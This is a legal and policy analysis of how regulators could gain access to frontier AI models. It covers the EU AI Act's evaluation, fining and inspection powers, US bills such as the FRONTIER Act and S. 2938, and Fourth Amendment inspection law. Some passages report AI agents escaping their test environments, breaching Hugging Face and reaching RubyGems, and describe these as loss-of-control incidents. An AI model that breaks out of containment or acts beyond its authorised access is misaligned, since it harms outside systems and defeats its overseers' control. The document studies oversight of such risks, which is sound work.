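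The main restriction is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission would struggle to justify demanding a model's weights, for example, if it wanted to know whether the model treats two groups of job applicants differently. The provider may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. On a natural reading, this stops the provider from leaving its filters on while the Commission tests what the model could do without them.

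The Commission may also order the provider to disable logging that could record its testers' activity, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This helps prevent the provider from inferring what the Commission suspects from its queries. But it also removes the records the provider would need to prove that an official copied something he shouldn't have or that a test damaged a system. The implementing regulation doesn't require the Commission to keep its own log, but the Commission should keep one that the provider can't access. Otherwise, neither side could settle a dispute about what the testers did.

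There is no minimum period for testing either. If the evaluation needs 20 business days, the official has to write that into the decision.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It may find them through an open call, keep a standing list, use a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. To judge whether an expert is independent, it has to consider:

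- ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months

The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically rules an expert out. Experts must also declare their interests, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before it appoints them. They owe the same professional secrecy as EU officials and are bound by the confidentiality duties in Article 78 of the Act. A provider may object to an expert and give reasons, but it can't block the appointment. Its objection is a ground for dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. This is hard to prove, since the provider may know little about the expert's finances.

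### From findings to fines

The Commission can use its investigative powers without first opening proceedings that can lead to a fine. A provider can therefore go through several requests and an evaluation without knowing whether the Commission is building a case against it.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the March 2026 draft set a minimum of 14 days. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes of evidence. The Commission can ignore late submissions, but it may extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons.

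Three weeks is still short for contesting a technical evaluation, particularly one run with the developer's logging switched off. The company can't see the Commission's file until it has received the findings, when it gets the documents they mention, with other people's business secrets removed. The company can also name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to the Commission. They can usually see the rest of the file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers, but they may not show it to the company.

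Anyone who obtains documents from the Commission's file may use them only for those proceedings or for related cases under the AI Act. Developers want this kind of limit on the use of their own information, but this one binds the people who read the file, not the Commission.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. It can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request or answering it incorrectly, refusing access to a model, or disobeying a measure such as an instruction to withdraw a model. A provider that refuses access can be fined even if its model is safe. If the provider appeals, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

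In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This time the Commission does need evidence of wrongdoing, namely a prima facie infringement (one apparent at first sight). Interim measures would therefore be unavailable if an evaluation revealed a frightening capability but the provider had assessed and mitigated the risk as the Act requires.

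The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, as does the opening of proceedings. The Commission can't take more than ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. Once a fine becomes final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

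### Entering premises

The power to evaluate models doesn't let officials inspect an office, a server room or an engineer's notes. The power to enter premises comes from *Article 75a* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Legislators added it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Article 75a covers only some AI systems, which are the products that companies build on models.

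| | General-purpose models (Articles 91 and 92) | Certain AI systems (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The model itself | Systems from the same company or group as the underlying model; systems built into very large online platforms or search engines |
| Requests for information | The provider must reply | No duty to reply to a simple request; the AI Office can also proceed by formal decision |
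| Entry to premises | No | Yes, within the EU; officials may copy records, question staff and seal rooms |
| Order to retain evidence | No | Yes, for data and documents needed to assess compliance |
| Limit on use | None in these articles | Only "for the purpose of this Regulation" |

Mondaq describes the systems in the table. ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, would be an example. The same company can therefore face an inspection over its chatbot but only requests and evaluations over the underlying model.

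The member states modelled the inspectors' powers on competition law, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the inspectors, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive and may ask for the AI Office's grounds for suspicion, but can't decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the case file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision is lawful, and its case law on inspections sets further limits.

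Officials may enter premises in the EU, so they could visit an American developer's European office but not its headquarters in California. They may also inspect remotely, which might give them access to more.

The use limit is looser than it appears because "this Regulation" means the entire AI Act. On its wording, officials could use records from an inspection of a chatbot to build a case about the model behind it. The limit also covers only information that officials collect under Article 75a, so it does not protect a developer that hands over its weights for an evaluation.

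### Does the Act reach internal testing?

It is doubtful that the Commission could have evaluated the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack before the attack. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions, and raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, relayed the report and added that both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The lawyers she cites say the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research.

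The Act's definitions, under which a provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market, support the sceptics. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have yet to agree on what the AI Office may do about a model before its release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, go further and say that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", according to The New Indian Express.

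The Commission disagrees, but its officials have described its position in different ways. It told Soares that providers' duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Yet a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, and that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Regnier similarly says the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the internal market.

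If the duties apply throughout a model's life, the AI Office has a good argument for evaluating an unreleased model before anything goes wrong. If the Act applies only after a model escapes, the Office has to wait for an accident that the evaluation should have helped to prevent.

The Commission has already treated at least one testing incident as covered by the Act. Soares reports that it admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. But this fits both versions of the Commission's position, because the models had reached an outside system.

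The narrower reading seems safer for an official to rely on until a court rules. The research exemption and the definition of a provider both count against the broader reading, but an attack on a real company is hard to describe as mere research. A developer could test the question by refusing access to an unreleased model and appealing against the resulting fine. Meanwhile, the AI Office can ask about security practices that protect both released and unreleased models. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said on 9 October that the first requests were about whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

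### How the procedure can fail

The procedure needs a specific purpose, such as establishing whether a named model, with its filters off, can break into a company network without human help. The provider can then see why the Commission wants a version without safeguards and can challenge a demand for anything unrelated. The testers also know which tests to prepare. A vague purpose such as "to investigate systemic risks" only repeats the legal ground and would justify almost any access. If the testers come across something outside the purpose, such as the model giving help with a pathogen, the official can open a second evaluation with its own reasons.

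Late access can make a good evaluation worthless. Boursorama reports that the American government had restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos outside the United States, and that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, negotiated for months before it could test the model. An EU official told AFP that the same could happen again. The Commission can now set a deadline for access, but it can't lift an American export order, and a developer facing both would argue that it had no lawful way to comply. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which the EU usually uses to make delay expensive, but doesn't set a rate for them. A wealthy developer might decide to risk a fine in a few years rather than give access today.

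The model may also be out of use by the time testers get access. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have shut down a model and moved to another. The power to order a company to retain evidence applies to AI systems, not to models, and covers only data and documents. An official could try to make preserving the model a condition of the access decision, but would have to send that decision before the company shut it down.

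The Commission may also lack the staff to do the testing. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, according to The New Indian Express. Benifei and Pandit both consider that too few. A report by Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, as Mätzler notes, but an evaluation that runs for weeks needs more than one person.

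Outside experts could fill the gap, but many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for a developer, either as employees or under contract. If the Commission applies its independence criteria strictly, few of them will qualify. Earlier work for the Commission is also a factor in judging independence. An official dealing with a dangerous model won't have time for an open call for experts. She could appoint members of the scientific panel at once, if they have weeks to spare, or draw on a standing list if the Commission had already compiled one.

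## What American law provides and what Congress is considering

No American agency has a power like Article 92's to test a frontier model over the developer's objection. Several bills in Congress would make access compulsory, but they differ on who would get it. The FRONTIER Act would give access to private verifiers hired by the developer, while an earlier Senate bill would give it to the Department of Energy.

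### Testing by consent

Both the early review under Executive Order 14409 and testing by CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, depend on the developer's agreement. Officials can therefore start without waiting for a statute, and the two sides can agree on security terms that suit a particular model. Consent also avoids most disputes about the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

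A developer can refuse to give testers access, or limit it less visibly by offering only a version with its filters on or allowing just three days for testing. Developers do have reasons to cooperate, since they want the government as a customer and can learn about weaknesses from its testers. But these incentives are weakest for a company that expects its model to do badly, which is the company officials most need to examine.

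In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would write the testing centre into law and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The centre would evaluate more models, but its guidelines would still be voluntary. The sponsors later split up the draft, and none of the resulting bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

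### What the states receive

California's SB 53 requires developers to report to the state but not to give it access to their models. Developers send incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the Office of Emergency Services, and the statute exempts both from the state's public records law. A legal gateway in the statute lets the office or the state attorney general pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The gateway doesn't restrict what recipients do with the reports.

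SB 53 allows a developer to redact the safety documents it publishes. The developer must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but the law doesn't require it to send that text to the state.

Under New York's RAISE Act, incident reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. A report that a model can break into payment systems would interest the department's bank and insurance supervisors, so what they are allowed to do with it will matter as soon as reporting begins.

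Illinois has gone further with SB 315. It requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, an overview of frontier AI law by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, a fact the company's own report might leave out. But a compliance audit checks whether a company follows the rules, and a company can fully follow a poor safety plan.

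The state approach is cheap and keeps model weights out of government hands. Critics object that officials still depend on the developer's account. California partly addresses this by penalising false statements and protecting employees who report dangers, which helps when someone inside the company knows about the problem.

### The private verifier in the FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal for compulsory access is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the scheme and license independent verification organisations.

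The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has the duties of those below it:

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report risks from internal use |
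| Very large frontier developer | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates, so a company that spends $4 billion a year on AI passes the $10 billion threshold within three years. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds by regulation but can't lower them.

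The annual auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The verifier of a very large developer has the harder task of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill's test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve weapons assistance, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

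Published descriptions slightly overstate the verifier's access. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the verifier has access to unredacted materials "at any time", but the bill requires "timely access upon request", so a developer could argue that it may take several days to answer a large request. The developer also only has to provide what is "reasonably necessary" for the assessment, although that includes access to staff and systems as well as documents. It may impose security rules if they are narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information.

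If the two sides disagree about what is necessary, the verifier must describe any material restriction in its report. The U.S. Attorney General can then sue for an injunction and for penalties of up to $1 million a day.

At least every six months, the verifier sends the same report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the findings before the Under Secretary sees them. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check a result or follow up on an incident.

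These duties expressly cover models that a company uses only internally. A verifier could therefore have examined a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack before anything went wrong, which the EU's AI Office might not have been able to do. The bill lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, so the developer would probably also have had to file a report within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that an incident had occurred.

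### From a referral to an emergency order

A verifier may refer any violation of the verification rules to the Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have opted in. If it determines that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, starting with a provisional order that lapses within 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence and disclose all the information behind the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on new findings.

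A violation can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful one can carry up to ten years in prison. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but can challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds.

An emergency order, unlike the EU's interim measures, doesn't require evidence that the developer has broken a rule. A company that had followed every rule could still have to switch off a dangerous model.

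Under the bill, officials could read six months of warnings and still have little power to act until the danger became imminent. A developer must answer the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, but the bill's verification section doesn't penalise ignoring them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier model and supports the bill, wants the government to have tools to make companies close known weaknesses earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

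### Who would read the reports

Sections 4 and 5 of the bill set out who receives the findings. They do not fit together well.

| Material | Under Secretary | US Attorney General | State attorneys general who opt in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual compliance audit (section 4) | Redacted copy, plus an unredacted copy under the redaction rule | Redacted copy | Redacted copy |
| Incident reports (section 4) | Full report | No clause sends it | Full report |
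| Verifier's six-monthly assessment (section 5) | Full report | Redacted copy; full report on request | Redacted copy, though another clause points to the full report |
| Verifier's supplemental report (section 5) | Full report | Unclear | Full report, with no redaction step |
| Material supporting an assessment (section 5) | On request | On request | No clause provides it |

Two neighbouring clauses conflict over which version of the six-monthly assessments state attorneys general receive. Section 5(j) requires the developer to send them a redacted copy, but section 5(k) lets them opt in to receive reports "pursuant to" section 5(f), which describes the original, unredacted report. The redacted reading seems better, because section 5(n) gives the unredacted version only to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General. State attorneys general would also have little need for their right to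 challenge overbroad redactions if they already had the full text. This reasoning doesn't resolve the question for supplemental reports, which are the most likely to describe a new and unrepaired danger, because the bill provides no redacted version of them.

An annual audit is also easier to redact than a verifier's assessment. The developer may cut text from an audit to protect trade secrets, its methods of preventing risk, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Cuts to an assessment are allowed on most of the same grounds, and for personal privacy, but only "to the extent reasonably necessary". If an official thinks a cut to an assessment goes too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and may read the original in private. Section 4, which covers audits, has no such procedure.

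Protection from public disclosure is also uneven. Section 5 exempts what the Under Secretary receives under that section from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law on public access to government records. Section 4 has no such exemption for incident reports, though FOIA's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, might cover much of their content. The section 5 exemption doesn't mention copies held by the Attorney General or the states, and FOIA doesn't apply to state agencies.

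Section 4 requires the Under Secretary to restrict incident reports to staff with a specific need to know, but neither section limits what the information can be used for. For example, a verifier might collect engineers' messages to find out why they skipped a test, and one message might suggest that the company misled its investors. The Attorney General may ask for the supporting material without giving a reason, and the Justice Department also prosecutes securities fraud. The bill would not stop prosecutors from using that message to open a case.

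A drafter could fix this by allowing section 5(n) requests only to enforce the Act, with named exceptions. If the files that come with an audit can go straight to a prosecutor, keeping the weights in private hands does little to prevent the general search that developers fear.

### Letting the government look for itself

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than rely on a private intermediary, and would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. On request, they would have to supply whatever the programme needed, which could include the model's code, training data, weights and architecture details. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model, and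 violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The programme would include classified testing and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. Officials could choose the tests themselves instead of relying on a verifier's choices, and change their approach based on the results. They could also compare several companies' models under the same conditions.

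The bill's purpose is broad. The "adverse AI incidents" the programme would study include loss of control and attacks on critical infrastructure, as well as serious erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. Antitrust investigators could plausibly claim to serve that purpose, so a rule restricting the information to the Act's purposes would exclude less than a developer might expect.

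This is what officials would see under each design:

| Design | What officials can see themselves | What they have to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal testing | The models and information that the developer offers | The developer's consent |
| State reporting laws | Incident reports, published safety documents and, in California, summaries of internal risks | The developer's account, with independent compliance audits in Illinois from 2028 |
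| FRONTIER Act | The verifier's reports and supporting material | The verifier's choice and conduct of tests |
| S. 2938 | The model, including its weights, code and training data | The department's own skill and security |

The FRONTIER Act would give the government many documents but no right to run the model. This would matter most in an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce has published relevant testing methods, she would have to apply them in a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order. For that assessment, she would have only the verifier's evidence or whatever access the developer chose to grant.

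### Captured verifiers and concentrated secrets

Opponents of private verification worry about capture, in which a verifier comes to serve the developer it checks. The developer chooses and pays its verifier. The bill bars large developers from making an annual auditor's fee depend on the result, but section 5 has no equivalent rule for verifiers and leaves conflicts of interest to regulations. Section 5 also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a verifier after a harsh report.

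The bill does counter the pressure in one way, by requiring that a verifier lose its licence if models it has verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. A verifier that stays silent to please a client could therefore lose its whole business. However, catastrophes are rare, so years may pass before a lax verifier is caught, and in the meantime it can win clients by being easy to work with. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report on verifiers' independence every year.

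Fathom argues for private verifiers on the grounds that the technology moves faster than any law can. Competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for new legislation, and the government can remove those whose work fails. That is a good argument for private testing, but developers don't have to choose their own verifiers for it to hold. The Under Secretary could assign verifiers from a list, with developers paying into a common fund, and verifiers would then compete to satisfy the regulator.

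The worry about government testing is that a department holding the weights of every leading model would be an extremely attractive target, and one breach could expose them all. Holding the weights could also give the administration in power detailed knowledge of every leading AI company. However, the Department of Energy has long experience guarding nuclear weapons secrets, and it could run many tests on developers' own servers without keeping a copy of the weights.

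AI companies' secrets may not be safe with the companies, either. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it deeper access than the US government has. Even if this is happening, it would be a poor reason to create a second place from which the secrets could leak.

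Private verification with access to unredacted files seems a better starting point than moving model weights into a government department, provided the regulator chooses the verifier. Officials should still have the power to run a test themselves when the verifier's evidence is inconclusive.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these federal proposals had become law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only H.R. 9925's introduction and referral to two committees. That month, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to Saxena.

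As introduced, the bill would preempt (override) state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of changes that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

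Other proposals would give officials different powers:

- The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown and require incident reports within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. It might therefore have missed the Hugging Face attack, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.
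- Anthropic's private draft bill would require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
- On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline. It includes evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access" and government authority to block unsafe models, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported.
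- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released an outline of a bipartisan safety bill, announced in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump prefers what Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes as "self-policing" by the industry. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. By Lau and colleagues' seat counts, Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract that much support, but he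 doesn't list compulsory access to models among such measures.

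## When a regulator may inspect without suspicion

Any American statute that compels access to a frontier model must satisfy the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches, which protects companies as well as people. Officials can usually inspect a company without suspecting it of wrongdoing, provided they select it by neutral criteria and it can contest the demand before facing a penalty. In a few heavily supervised industries, they can enter the premises without a judge's approval. Which rules would apply to frontier AI depends mainly on whether officials enter the company's premises or only ask for records, and on whether courts would count frontier AI among those industries.

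### Entering premises

The Supreme Court held in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) that a housing inspector needed a warrant to enter a home without the occupier's consent. During a routine annual inspection, a San Francisco inspector learned that Roland Camara was living on a ground floor that the building's permit did not allow as a home. Camara refused to let him in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. Judge Hartz (2024), in *Johnson v. Smith*, an appeal about dog kennels discussed below, recounts the Court's reasoning that without a warrant, an occupier can't tell whether the inspection is necessary, how far it may go or whether the inspector has any authority.

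A warrant normally requires probable cause, which in a criminal case means good reason to believe that the place to be searched holds evidence. The Court relaxed that requirement for inspections. A judge may approve one if the city chooses buildings by reasonable standards, such as the time since the last visit, the type of building or the condition of the area. The inspector needs no information about Camara's flat in particular. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided with *Camara*, the Court applied the same rule to a commercial warehouse. Officials can still enter without a warrant in an emergency.

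Under these cases, an agency with statutory authority could get a warrant to inspect a developer's offices if a published plan called for a yearly visit to every developer above 10^26 operations. The judge would check that the plan is reasonable and that the developer falls under it. If Congress made the early review under Executive Order 14409 compulsory, it would fit this rule badly because the order publishes no criteria for choosing models.

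In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that it was unconstitutional for federal law to let workplace safety inspectors search the working areas of practically any business without a warrant. The case arose after an inspector who had received no complaint tried to search an electrical and plumbing firm and the manager turned him away. One reason for the ruling was that the law gave inspectors "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search.

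The government had argued that owners would hide violations while the inspector obtained a warrant. The Court answered that most businesses consent to inspection, and that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise. Any AI regulator that wants to inspect without warrants will have to overcome this reasoning.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

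The Court had already allowed inspections of liquor and gun dealers without a warrant. A gun dealer who accepts a federal licence knows that officials will inspect his records and stock, so he can expect less privacy. But in the liquor case, *Colonnade Catering* (1970), agents had broken the lock on a storeroom, and the Court held that the statute allowed only a fine when a dealer refused entry.

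*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) extended the exception to mines, including stone quarries. The statute required inspectors to visit underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice, without advance notice. A quarry company objected that the federal government had regulated quarries only since 1966. The Court replied that a long history of regulation can't be essential, because otherwise the exception could not cover a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power. It also noted that inspectors could not force their way in. If an operator refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an injunction, and the operator could raise any privacy concerns there.

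*New York v. Burger* (1987), about a junkyard that dismantled cars, turned these rulings into a test. In a closely regulated industry, an inspection without a warrant is lawful on three conditions:

1. A substantial government interest lies behind the regulation.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to further it.
3. The inspection programme is certain and regular enough to replace a warrant. The statute has to give owners notice of the inspections and their scope, and it has to limit the inspectors' discretion.

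New York's law allowing police to inspect junkyards without suspicion met the constitutional test. The state wanted to reduce car theft, and stolen parts move through junkyards quickly, so a delayed inspection could miss them. The law also limited police to examining records, vehicles and parts during business hours.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court read the exception for closely regulated industries narrowly. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a hotelier who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court held that hotels were not closely regulated, because licensing, tax and hygiene rules apply to many businesses and nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The city therefore had to offer precompliance review, a chance for the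 hotel to have a neutral decision-maker examine the demand before it could be penalized for refusing.

Such a review can be simple. According to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, the Court noted that review is necessary only in the rare case where a hotel objects, and the Court has never prescribed a form for it. Officers can guard the register until the hearing.

In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Lower courts have recognised more. Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026) reports a complaint from the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against such inspections, that the label now covers pharmacies, day care centres, commercial fisheries and jewellers. So the short list in *Patel* doesn't by itself exclude AI developers.

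### Demanding documents

An agency needs much less justification to demand documents than to enter premises. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court said that an agency may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must be within the agency's authority and reasonably definite, and the information must be reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

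The requirements for a subpoena are light because no official enters the building. The company gathers the papers itself, and it can ask a court to narrow the demand. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (Brookins, Unikowsky and Marshall, 2026) explains that the Court allowed a subpoena without a warrant in *Donovan v. Lone Steer* (1984) for this reason. The employer could challenge the subpoena as unreasonable before facing any penalty. The hotel registers in *Patel* were documents too, but Los Angeles demanded them on the spot and gave the hotelier no chance to object.

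If Congress authorised an agency to supervise frontier AI, the agency could therefore ask every developer for its test reports each year without suspecting any developer of wrongdoing.

This approach is harder to defend when the demand is sweeping and recurs indefinitely. In 2018 New York City passed a law requiring home-rental platforms to hand over records on all their local hosts every month. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal district judge blocked the law before it took effect, holding that it was probably an unreasonable search because of the scale of the demand and the lack of any link to a suspected violation. The ruling was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that *Morton Salt* doesn't cover a standing order for a company's entire customer database.

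Seven years later, another judge of the same court upheld a similar demand. New York's taxi regulator requires car-hire companies to report the time, driver and location of every trip. They must send these records monthly for as long as they operate in the city, according to the Cato Institute's *Wheely v. City of New York*. Wheely, a company that wants to compete on privacy, challenged the rules and lost on 10 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026) reported.

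Judge Colleen McMahon gave two independent grounds for her ruling. First, she found that car hire is closely regulated and that its reporting rules are acceptable because they fix in advance who must report what and when. Second, she found that companies had precompliance review anyway, because they could challenge the rules in state court without facing penalties in the meantime. Wheely appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Wheely, still listed the case as pending in August.

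In the Chamber's brief, Brookins and colleagues make a good objection to the second ground. Review normally lets a company argue that a particular demand is too broad. Under the taxi rules nobody makes a particular demand, so a company can challenge only the rule itself. If the chance to challenge a rule were enough to make it constitutional, every challenge would fail. An AI statute could avoid this problem by letting developers contest each demand separately.

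The brief is less convincing on history. It argues that the exception needs something like hundreds of years of close regulation, which is hard to reconcile with *Dewey*. In a footnote that anyone defending an AI inspection law would quote, it concedes that a shorter history may be enough where the need for oversight is especially urgent, as with guns.

The brief's alternative to bulk collection would suit AI developers well. The brief suggests that the city require companies to keep their trip records, and that the city subpoena only the records it needs after a crash or complaint. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to keep all transcripts of their internal agents for, say, a year, and request only those from a named test or incident. California's summaries of internal risk are even easier to defend, because the developer writes them and they needn't contain any user's data.

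A demand for a monthly copy of every conversation with a chatbot would probably be the hardest for a regulator to justify. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they use a geofence warrant to demand smartphone users' location data from a company, according to *High Court Remands Geofencing Cases In Wake Of New Rules* (Quinlan, 2026). The cases concern criminal investigations, but the ruling makes it harder to argue that a bulk demand for users' data doesn't count as a search merely because a company holds the data.

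### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

*Johnson v. Smith* gives the fullest recent account of how to decide when a regulator may inspect without suspicion. Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at his home in Kansas, where state law lets officials inspect kennels without a warrant or notice. The trial court dismissed his challenge. In June 2024 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the law in place but sent his Fourth Amendment claim back for evidence on whether such kennels are closely regulated and, if so, whether warrantless inspections are reasonable.

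Judge Hartz drew four factors from the Supreme Court's decisions:

- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry
- how extensive and intrusive the regulation is
- whether other jurisdictions regulate the industry in a similar way
- whether the industry would threaten public welfare if nobody regulated it

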